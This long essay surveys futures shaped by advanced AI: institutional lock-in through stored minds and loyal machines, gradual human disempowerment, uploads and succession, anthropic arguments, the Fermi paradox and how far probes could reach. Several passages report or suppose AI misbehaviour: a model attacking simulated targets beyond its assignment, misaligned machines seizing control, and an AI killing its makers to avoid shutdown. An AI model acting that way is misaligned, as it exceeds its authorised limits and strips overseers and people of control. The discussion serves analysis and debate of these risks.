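No human government has come close to lasting a million years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) trace past failures to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion at home. Death may matter less than one would expect. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove all four causes. They call a feature of the future "locked in" once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has shrunk a great deal. They claim that lock-in would be feasible, but say much less about whether it is likely.

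The argument starts with how an institution could preserve its founders' judgement. A written constitution preserves their words but little of their judgement, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about gene editing. An institution could instead store a whole mind, either a scan of a human brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. When a new kind of case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask it.

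The stored mind would have to survive damage to its memory. The simplest protection is to keep many copies, compare them regularly, and reset every bit to the value that most copies hold. If there are n copies, an odd number, and each has an independent chance p of holding the wrong value when the machines compare them, the chance that the majority is wrong is

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

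where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. Suppose p is 1 percent. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 comparisons. With eleven copies it is wrong about once in two billion, and with 101 copies the chance is about 10^-73. A mind of 10^15 bits, checked once a year until the last stars burn out in 10^14 years, would then have about one chance in 10^44 of suffering a single uncorrected error. The copies have to fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that no earthquake or meteor could damage them all.

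A perfect record of a goal is useless unless the machines acting on it share the goal. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Reuters described a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Next Web reported that an earlier model, with its hacking safeguards switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026).

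Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment. The machines could be slow, expensive and about as clever as people, because an institution that already ruled the world could forbid anyone to build faster ones. If alignment fails altogether, the researchers expect misaligned machines to end up in charge, and those machines could preserve their own goals by the same methods.

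Even machines that start out loyal may change as they learn, because new knowledge can alter how they understand their goal. The three authors cannot rule this out, so they propose safeguards. The institution could often reset its machines to versions it had already tested. Before an important decision, it could wake several copies of the original judge, give each the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agree. Machines that had seen less of the world could check the work of those that had seen more. If some argument kept changing the judges' minds, the institution could forbid anyone to consider it. An incoherent set of values might therefore last as long as the institution prevented all progress in philosophy.

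The institution must also be impossible to overthrow. The authors assume that it begins with unchallenged military and economic power, perhaps because most great powers agreed to create it. Its soldiers, police and engineers would be machines that shared its goal, so it could not fall to a mutiny or a strike. It could also afford to watch everybody. In 2022, chips that probably matched the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, that would fall to $88 a year.

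Natural disasters would be unlikely to end such an order. Ord estimates the risk that they destroy civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century, so a civilisation facing no other danger would last about a million years on average. Machines should last longer, because asteroids and giant eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. They would have to leave Earth before the ageing Sun destroyed it. After that, the remaining threats would be alien civilisations of similar strength, the exhaustion of usable energy, and physical events nobody has foreseen. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

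Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "Most important century"*, called his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and listed it among the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the far future. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail. The storage it describes is close to ordinary engineering, but the loyal machines and single unchallenged power it requires are harder to achieve, since nobody has produced either.

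The authors give one reason to expect lock-in eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will sooner or later enter one. But the argument works only if leaving is much less likely than entering. With one chance in 10,000 each year of entering a stable state and one in a billion of leaving it, society would spend 99.999 percent of its time in stable states. If the two chances were equal, it would spend only half its time in them.

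A locked-in order also need not be good or chosen by most people. Its founders could permanently fix the position of one religion. They could also fix only people's right to vote, so that human goals would keep their influence and could still change.

### Would distant settlements drift?

Supervisors can correct a machine only if they can reach it in time. Suppose a settlement lies 1 billion light years away when Earth sends it a question. In a universe that did not expand, the answer would arrive after 2 billion years. In ours, distances between remote galaxies now grow by about 7 percent every billion years, so the question takes about 1.04 billion years to arrive. By then the gap has widened to 1.07 billion light years and is still growing, so the answer takes another 1.11 billion years to return. Earth would wait about 2.15 billion years in total; that long ago, life on Earth was almost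 entirely single-celled.

Messages would take too long for any government to run such a settlement, but delay alone would not change anyone's goals. If the goals of two settlements drifted apart, the cause would be faults within each one, just as two clocks drift apart even in the same room. A settlement with a perfect copy of the founders' judgement would not need to consult Earth. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that every expedition could carry the same stored minds, along with an agreed procedure for settling differences if two branches ever met.

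Even a tiny chance of drift in each settlement becomes a large chance overall when there are enough settlements. To expect fewer than one failure among a billion settlements over 100 billion years, each settlement's chance of failure would have to stay below 10^-14 per million years. Copying errors can easily be kept below that rate, as the example of 101 copies shows, but nobody knows whether machines that keep learning could be that reliable. Settlements might also disagree without any of them making an error, if the founders told them to protect people but never made clear whether an uploaded copy is a person.

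A single failure would do the most damage early on, while a settlement with new goals could still claim empty space ahead of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson described a future of this kind in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which colonists vary widely and selection strongly favors those who spread fastest. Once loyal settlements held all the surrounding galaxies, a rebel could grow only by conquest, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Later still, the expansion of the universe will separate the groups of galaxies completely, so settlements in one group could neither harm nor correct those in another.

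### How people could lose control without a revolt

People might lose their influence even if every machine did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. Companies have to please customers, who have money because companies need workers. If machines can do the work more cheaply, companies no longer need those workers, who then lose the wages that gave them influence as customers.

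Governments also need people as taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. An ideology that ruined its followers used to weaken along with them. If machines could spread it, it could survive without healthy followers, or without any human followers.

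Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a well-run government might not rescue people from a failing labour market, because an income from the state makes them depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend part of that profit on lobbying and advertising to defend the change.

People need not become poor for this to happen. Suppose machines run 1 percent of the economy for purposes people don't care about, and the rest serves people. The machines' part grows by 5 percent a year and the part that serves people by 2 percent. After 300 years, the part that serves people has grown 380-fold but makes up less than 2 percent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford to live.

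*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. People delegate decisions all the time and remain in charge because they can take those decisions back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how that ability could disappear. Each time officials bypass human judgement, fewer people keep the skill and standing to challenge the machines, until voters have formal rights but little power.

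Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that people would still own the machines. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who could have AI advisers invest it for them. Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection in an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson expects most people to lose influence, but thinks the few who own capital or run governments and AI companies would keep theirs. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves every human powerless is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

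Ownership may protect people less than Davidson expects. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also exist only while somebody enforces them. Other defenders of the argument point out that officials collect taxes in the British king's name, but he cannot spend them. But kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded and James II was driven from the throne after conflicts with Parliament.

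Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios in which humans gradually lose control include the feedback that makes matters worse but ignore the strikes, revolts and political movements that push the other way. He cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less plausible. These are good reasons to doubt that people would give up control without resisting, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites lost, and a government with robot police would have less to fear from a crowd than past governments did.

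Whether humans keep control may therefore depend on timing. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on people keeping the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reason to look after citizens.

The far future depends greatly on whether all humans lose influence or only most of them. If a dozen people controlled the machines and locked in their wishes, human goals would dominate the cosmos, though nearly all humans would have no say in them. If nobody controlled the machines, the outcome in which they serve human institutions would have become the one in which they have their own goals, perhaps without anyone noticing when it happened. A government can bring about either result by choosing whom its machines obey. Machines that obey the president could make him a dictator, while machines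 that obey the state as an institution might leave officials only to approve the machines' decisions.

### Uploads, mergers and heirs

People might become machines instead of having to control them. To upload a person, engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to run it as software. To merge with a machine, someone would gradually add artificial parts to their brain or replace existing parts with them. Both are far beyond present technology. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI to arrive before uploads, so machines may already run the world when the first people are uploaded.

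Uploads could copy themselves and run faster than living brains, which would remove most of the disadvantages of being human. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), as Kulveit and colleagues summarize it, describes a future in which competition fills the economy with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Uploads would then dominate in all three senses, but most humans alive today would have no copies among them. Competition could also change the uploads themselves. An upload who gave up music and friendship to work longer hours might earn enough to make more copies, and after many rounds of copying few music lovers would be left.

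Whether an uploaded person is the same person is a version of the old dispute about personal identity. In *Mind Children*, Moravec defended "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and survives if that process continues in other hardware. Opponents think a person is a living body, so the upload is only a very good imitation. The hardest case for Moravec is a scanner that leaves the original unharmed. Two people then remember the same childhood, but one can die while the other lives, so they cannot both be the person who entered the scanner. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity matters less than people think, and that we should care instead about whether our memories, intentions and character continue.

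A successor could inherit from us without being the same person, as children do from their parents. Whether it counts as our heir could depend on where it came from, what culture it carries, or what it cares about, and these criteria may conflict. An upload whose owners had edited it to care only about work would have a human origin but hardly any human values. An alien civilisation might share our values even though neither its origin nor its culture came from us. An AI that learned from human books descends from human culture, and Moravec would have counted it as our child. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such an AI may have learned only to predict what people write, which it can do without wanting what they want.

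### Limiting AI or staying near home

A civilisation might decide to build no superintelligence, or to leave most of the universe alone. Humans would then dominate only a small part of the universe. They would do most of the thinking there and control what they used, mainly because nobody else was present.

The competition described earlier would make such a ban difficult to enforce. Finnveden and colleagues note that, to maintain lock-in, a dominant institution might have to ban AI systems better than its own and prevent unauthorised space travel. Loyal machines of roughly human ability could enforce both bans for far longer than any human police force. The most durable way to keep AI limited may therefore be to give a limited AI permanent power over everyone, which many supporters of a ban would find hard to accept. The institution would also have to plan for the Sun's brightening, which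 will probably end complex life on Earth within one or two billion years. A civilisation that never left would disappear while most stars were still young.

### Would succession be a good thing?

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the learning methods behind much of modern AI, discussed whether machines will replace humans and whether they should. He argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI or augmented humans would inevitably succeed us. These four claims are predictions, so someone could accept them all and still think the outcome would be terrible.

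Sutton also welcomes the change because he sees it as a great stage in the history of the universe, in which designed minds follow evolved ones. He thinks people may regard the machines as their offspring and take pride in them. Moravec felt much the same about his "artificial progeny". Davidson's more cautious reason, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so if an AI really did share our aims, not letting it decide could be a grave mistake. Others add that groups have often lost relative power as economies grew, and that hardly anyone now regrets the decline of the aristocracy.

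Yudkowsky and Soares consider succession a catastrophe, though they don't object to machines as such. Soares wrote in *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free* (2023) that he would welcome a future shared with very strange minds. He fears that an AI won't care about such a future, because the wish to share is a value humans happen to have and training may not produce it. Both also reject Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable, since governments could agree to stop the research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also warned of the unconscious future that Rees and Livio think bleak, calling it a "Disneyland with no children".

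Much of this disagreement is about what the machines would be like, which is partly a factual question. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break 209 conclusions about existential risk, drawn from podcast interviews about AI, into their premises. They similarly found that optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable.

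Facts alone would not settle whether a future controlled by machines would be a failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a permanent loss of human influence as a failure even if people remain numerous and prosperous, but acknowledges that any judgement about which kinds of influence matter depends partly on values. Someone who cares only about how much happiness the universe contains may see no loss if the machines are happy, while someone who thinks people have a right to decide their own future will object even to wise and happy successors, unless people have agreed to the change.

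Those who hope for successors still have a reason to wait. Nobody could undo a handover to machines that turned out to value nothing, and even a million years' delay would use up almost none of the time stars will keep shining. But a civilisation that waits may destroy itself before it has any successors.

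## Do our own existence and the silent sky count against a machine future?

If machines will do nearly all the thinking in the universe, it may seem odd that we are human. It may also seem odd that nobody has seen machines from another star, since many stars are billions of years older than the Sun. Some authors take these facts as evidence that something usually prevents a machine future, even if they cannot say what.

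### The argument from being human

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if AIs were going to have most of the conscious experience in the universe, it would be very unusual to have a human mind. He concludes that we will probably not create superintelligent AI. He relies on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the actual observers in your reference class (the group you count yourself among), including those not yet born.

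Suppose only two futures are possible and they seem equally likely at first. In the small future, 2 × 10^11 observers ever live. In the large one, 10^20 do, and nearly all of them are AIs. About 10^11 people have been born so far, so we are among the first 10^11 observers in either case. A randomly chosen observer would be among the first 10^11 with a probability of 0.5 in the small future and 10^-9 in the large one. Our position is therefore 5 × 10^8 times as probable in the small future, which turns even odds into 500 million to one against the large future. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, the last person in the small future would be born in less than 800 years.

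Pereira uses an example from John Leslie to defend the seemingly absurd idea that people who don't exist yet should affect what we believe. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later one. If you receive an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because if everyone did so, five thousand would win and only three would lose. Pereira's own example is a gene with two variants, one of which 95 percent of people carry. If you know which variant you have but not which is common, you should be 95 percent confident that yours is the common one.

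Both examples are convincing, but the total number of observers is fixed in each. There are 5,003 people with emeralds whatever the century, and the population is the same size whichever gene is common. In the AI case, the total is uncertain, and another rule that agrees with Pereira in both of his examples gives a different answer.

This rule is the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. The large future has 10^20/(2 × 10^11), or 5 × 10^8, times as many observers as the small one, so it starts with an advantage of 500 million to one. Learning that you are among the first 10^11 then favours the small future by exactly the same factor, and the odds are even again. This happens whatever the numbers are. If a future has a prior probability P and contains N observers, and you find yourself among the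 first n, its final weight is

P × N × (n/N) = P × n.

N has disappeared, so being early tells you nothing about how many observers will come later. Pereira does not discuss this reply.

Self-indication and self-sampling both have consequences that are hard to accept. Bostrom imagined physicists choosing between two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Under self-indication, they would not need an experiment, because the theory with more observers would already be a trillion times as likely to be true. He also imagined Adam and Eve, who know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Under self-sampling, they could be almost certain that Eve would not become pregnant, since otherwise they would be improbably early among all humans. Anyone who uses self-sampling to argue against a machine future should be ready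 to accept this conclusion too. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule that avoids both results.

### Which minds count?

Even under self-sampling, the argument depends on the reference class. If only humans belong to it, any number of AIs could exist without making our position more surprising. Pereira includes every conscious being in all of space and time, but other animals vastly outnumber humans, which would make our being human surprising. He therefore weights observers by how much consciousness they have, so that we should think of ourselves as a random piece of experience rather than a random mind. In the same way, a random point on the Earth's surface is probably in water, although there are more countries than oceans. He admits that nobody knows whether humans have enough consciousness to outweigh all the other animals. The weighting also looks ad hoc, because he adopts it to make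 humans typical today and then uses our being typical to predict the future.

The choice of weighting matters most if a few vast minds dominate the future. Suppose ten machine minds run the galaxy for a billion years. If we count observers, the machines add only ten, and our being human is no surprise. If we count years of experience instead, the machines have 10^10, while 2 × 10^11 people who live fifty years each have 10^13, so humans are still typical. But if the machines think a million times faster than we do, they have the equivalent of 10^16 years, a thousand times the human total. Pereira's weighting raises their share further if each of their moments also contains more consciousness than ours. Our being human can therefore be unsurprising or extremely surprising given the same future, depending on how we measure consciousness, which nobody knows how to do.

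The argument from our being human counts only against futures with conscious machines, because unconscious machines are not observers. Anyone who accepts it should therefore think the unconscious future that Bostrom feared more likely in comparison. Pereira considers the philosopher John Searle's argument that a digital computer only manipulates symbols and so understands nothing, and replies that single nerve cells understand nothing either. But if Searle is right, our being human is no evidence against a universe full of digital machines.

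Machines might also simulate so many people that being human would be ordinary even in a universe run by machines. Pereira doubts that there would be enough simulated people for this, because simulations use computing power that could otherwise run larger minds. He allows that a simulation could save computing power by including less detail in the surroundings and concentrating on the inhabitants, but he sees no sign that we live in a world simplified in this way.

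In *The Observer Class Hypothesis* (2018), the physicist Travis Garrett reverses the argument by supposing that the typical observer is a mind that never stops growing. However old such a mind becomes, nearly all of its growth is still to come, so it always finds itself near the beginning of its history, as we do. His version works only if minds can grow without limit, and he concedes that the complexity of the universe currently looks finite.

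If space is infinite, it could contain infinitely many humans and infinitely many AIs, and the fraction who are human would then depend on the order of counting. Similarly, if the whole numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, only a third of them are even. Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Universe Learning Itself*, note that cosmologists have not agreed on a rule for assigning probabilities in an infinite universe. Without such a rule, nobody can say how typical we are.

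### What the silence limits

The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. Machines make his question harder to answer, because they could spread using so little energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about the energy of the sunlight that a square kilometre of space near the Earth receives in nine hours. It could cross the galaxy in 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Yet searches for radio signals have found nothing. Astronomers have also looked for the excess heat of galaxies whose inhabitants use most of the starlight, and have found no clear case.

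*Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021) uses "great filter" to mean whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation visible across the universe. The prospects for a machine future depend on whether we have already passed it. Suppose the Milky Way has had 10^10 suitable planets, that technological civilisations arise on a fraction a of them, and that a fraction b of those civilisations spread among the stars. The expected number that spread is 10^10 × a × b. If this number were 5, the chance that none had spread would be e^-5, or less than 1 percent. We see none, so the expected number is probably below 5. If a is 10^-10, b can be close to 1, and there may be no filter ahead of us. If a is 10^-4, b can hardly be more than a few in a million, and we should expect to fail to spread too.

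Silence therefore counts against a machine future only if civilisations like ours are common. It counts equally against a future in which living people settle the galaxy, because we would notice them too.

The simplest explanation is that such civilisations are rare. A filter that left the galaxy silent would have to stop life almost every time, and it is hard to think of a single danger that could. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that the filter may instead be many smaller risks combined. If life had to survive fifty separate dangers, with a 60 percent chance of surviving each, it would get through them all on only about one planet in 120 billion.

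### Far away and expanding fast

Machine civilisations might instead be common across the universe but too far away for us to have seen them. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-parameter model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there.

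One parameter is the number of hard steps between dead matter and a grabby civilisation. A hard step is one that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T rises as T^n, so if n is six, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. On a planet that does succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the habitable window. The number of steps is therefore roughly the length of the window divided by one gap, minus one. Earth's window for complex life is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which suggests 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about four steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and using that as the gap suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and his co-authors use six as their middle estimate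 and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

Another parameter sets how often grabby civilisations appear. The researchers estimate it by assuming that today's date is typical of the dates on which such civilisations begin. This assumption requires only that humans have some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years.

The last parameter is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from the fact that we see no other civilisations. If a civilisation spreads at half the speed of light, its ships have reached only 0.5^3, or an eighth, of the space from which its light is visible, so most observers in that space would see it coming. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the ships have reached 97 percent of that space. Almost everyone who could have seen them is then already inside their territory, and people like us could only have evolved outside it.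 Since we see nothing, they conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, which would suit small machines far better than ships with living crews. Commenters on *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light* point out that expansion at the speed of light would give no warning.

Under these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually hold between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. If the model is right, the silent sky is compatible with a future dominated by machines, though they may not come from Earth.

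The main evidence for the model is that humans seem to have appeared early. Small stars will shine for trillions of years, and under the hard-steps rule advanced life is much more likely to arise on long-lived planets. The researchers calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared early, because they would fill the universe before later advanced life could evolve.

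But this puzzle arises only if we expect our date to be typical, so it depends on similar reasoning to Pereira's argument. The reference class matters here too. The model compares us with other civilisations at the time they begin. If it compared us with every observer who will ever live in a grabby civilisation, we would be extremely unusual, and the model would make our existence more surprising instead of less.

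### Expanding quietly

The speed estimate also assumes that we could see where a grabby civilisation had been. Ivliev argues that machines might spread in small, dormant probes that use little power and rarely send signals. He is replying to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who suggested in 2026 that rational AIs would see no point in a galactic empire if its main purpose was prestige. Ivliev thinks that such AIs would still want backups. He lets p be the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation confined to one place, V the value it puts on surviving, and c the cost of sending probes, and concludes that it should send them if

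pV > c.

This leaves out the chance q that the backup works and the harm h expected if it becomes a rival. A fuller condition would be pqV > c + h. Probes may need so few resources that c is negligible, but a civilisation that feared its own copies might estimate h to be very high and stay at home.

Ivliev does not think quiet probes fully explain the silence. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 targets he assumes lie within 100 light years. If each probe then built two or three more from local materials, there could be up to a billion within a few million years. An old machine civilisation in our part of the galaxy would therefore probably have left something in the solar system. Nobody has found such an object, though nobody has searched the Moon or the asteroids thoroughly. He concludes that no such civilisation ever arose within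 reach of us.

Ivliev also points out that universal restraint fails if a single civilisation expands, but this objection applies equally to his own proposal. Even if many civilisations expanded quietly, a single one that chose to use all the available starlight would be visible. Quiet machines would also not dominate the universe's resources in the way Moravec predicted, because they would leave nearly all of its matter and energy unused. For now, the same is true of civilisations that lie dormant until the universe is colder, a strategy called aestivation.

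### Does AI destroy its makers?

Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI destroys most civilisations before they can settle a second planet. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter*, had already raised the possibility. Michael Garrett expects AI to surpass its makers within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might take centuries, so he gives a technological civilisation only 100 to 200 years. He then uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which civilisations appear by how long they last. On optimistic assumptions about life, one appears in the galaxy every hundred years, so the number that exist at any time is

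N ≈ 0.01 × L,

where L is their lifetime in years. With L between 100 and 200, there would be only one or two in the whole galaxy, and it would be no surprise that we haven't heard from them.

However, L covers only the makers. If an AI kills its makers with an engineered virus, one of the dangers he describes, the AI survives and could build probes and spread. He accepts that postbiological civilisations would be especially well suited to space, and Rees expects any aliens we detect to be machines for much the same reason. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) quotes Hanson's remark that the disaster cannot be a hostile superintelligence, because we ought to be able to see one.

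Michael Garrett's explanation works only if the machines almost always perish along with their makers. By his own figures, one new civilisation arises every hundred years, which makes 50 million over the past 5 billion years if the rate was constant. If AI destroyed every one of them and only one AI in a million then spread through the galaxy, there would have been about fifty such expansions, and any one of them could have reached us long ago.

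He suggests that AI in command of weapons might start a nuclear war before any machine could survive without people, which could destroy both. The forum post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that an AI able to destroy its makers may still be badly built. Its goals might contradict one another, or change whenever it examined them, so that it broke down before it expanded. Either could happen often, but it is hard to see why one or the other would happen 50 million times in a row.

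The AI might also survive and not want to expand, like the contemplative machines that Rees and Livio imagine. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably have some interest in expanding. That seems right if it killed them for their resources, but it might have killed them by accident or to stop them from switching it off.

### If most civilisations like ours fail

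The self-indication assumption removes the objection from our being human, but it makes the silence more worrying. It favours hypotheses that put more observers in our position, and civilisations that fail early contain many such observers. Hanson and colleagues use R for the number of ordinary civilisations for each one that becomes grabby, and they note that self-indication favours larger values of R in proportion. Suppose R is either 100 or 10,000, both seem equally likely beforehand, and the number of grabby civilisations is the same in each case. Self-indication then makes the larger value a hundred times as likely as the smaller, because it puts a hundred times as many people in our position. Our chance of becoming grabby is 1 percent if R is 100 and 0.01 percent if R is 10,000.

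Self-sampling also favours a large R if the reference class includes the machines, because being human is then less unusual if few civilisations produce machines. One can avoid this pessimism only by using self-sampling and leaving the machines out of the reference class.

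## How much of the universe could be reached, and for how long?

A civilisation that sends out probes will reach only a small part of the universe it can observe. Astronomers can in principle observe matter that is now as far as 46.4 billion light years away, because its light set out when the universe was young and everything was much closer together. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could reach only galaxies inside the event horizon, which is now 16.5 billion light years away.

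Ord shows that light can travel at most 62.9 billion light years between the Big Bang and the infinite future, measured on a map of where the galaxies are today. Light that has been travelling since the Big Bang and is passing Earth now has covered 46.4 billion light years, which leaves 16.5 billion. A probe leaving Earth now cannot travel farther than that.

The reachable sphere fills (16.5/46.4)^3, or about 4.5 percent, of the observable volume. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, out of some 400 billion in the observable universe, though surveys may have missed many small, faint ones. Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light years away recede faster than light, but a probe could still reach the nearest ones. The expansion of space also carries the probe away from Earth, so its distance from us can grow faster than the speed of light too.

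About three galaxies move out of reach each year, which is one part in 5 billion of the reachable total. A delay of a million years would put 0.02 percent of these galaxies out of reach, 100 million years would put 2 percent out of reach, and a billion years 20 percent. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable. Ord concludes that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the probes' speed or chance of success by even one part in 5 billion.

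Speed matters far more. A probe that maintains a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far as light does, so it can reach only a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. Below about 0.2 percent of the speed of light, a probe cannot escape the Milky Way.

A probe also has to fire its engines to maintain its speed, because the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. A coasting probe catches up with galaxies that are moving away from its starting point, so it passes each one more slowly than the last. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how far coasting probes would get. The table compares those distances with the distances for probes that maintain their speed.

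| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Reach at constant speed (billion light years) | Reach when coasting (billion light years) | Galaxies within coasting reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 13.2 | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 16.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's count of bright galaxies, which gives fewer than half as many per unit of volume as Ord's.

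Travellers at the speed of light would need 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion years to reach 99 percent of them. Stars would still be shining when they arrived. But a probe that went more than 8.2 billion light years could never return or get a message home, because it would start back, or send the message, too late to overcome the expansion of the universe.

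Expansion through space also cannot keep pace with ordinary economic growth for long. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) consider a civilisation that draws its energy from stars spread evenly around it. If its energy use grows at a yearly rate r, its border must move outwards at a speed of r/3 times the civilisation's radius. The border cannot move faster than light, so growth has to slow when the radius reaches 3c/r, where c is the speed of light. At 2 percent growth a year, that radius is only 150 light years.

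### Probes to every reachable galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that a single solar system could launch probes to all the galaxies within reach using six hours of the Sun's energy output or less. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid, uses rock and sunlight to make copies of itself, and launches them at other stars.

They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, including an AI to run it. They defend this figure by comparison with living things. An acorn can weigh a gram, and it builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. DNA stores about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, so information need not weigh much. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980.

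The launcher can stay at home, but the probe has to carry whatever it needs to stop. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, the speed it can lose is

Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)],

where m₀ is its mass before braking and m₁ its mass afterwards. Because the masses appear inside a logarithm, a somewhat slower exhaust requires enormously more fuel. A fission rocket's exhaust reaches about 4 percent of the speed of light. To stop 30 grams from half the speed of light, it would need to start with 31 tonnes. From 80 percent it would need 32 million tonnes, and from 99 percent it would need more than the mass of Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each type of brake to a speed that it can handle.

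| Brake | Launch speed | Launch mass | Probes per galaxy | Solar output needed for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None, only the expansion of space | 99% | 1 kg | 40 | 24 minutes |

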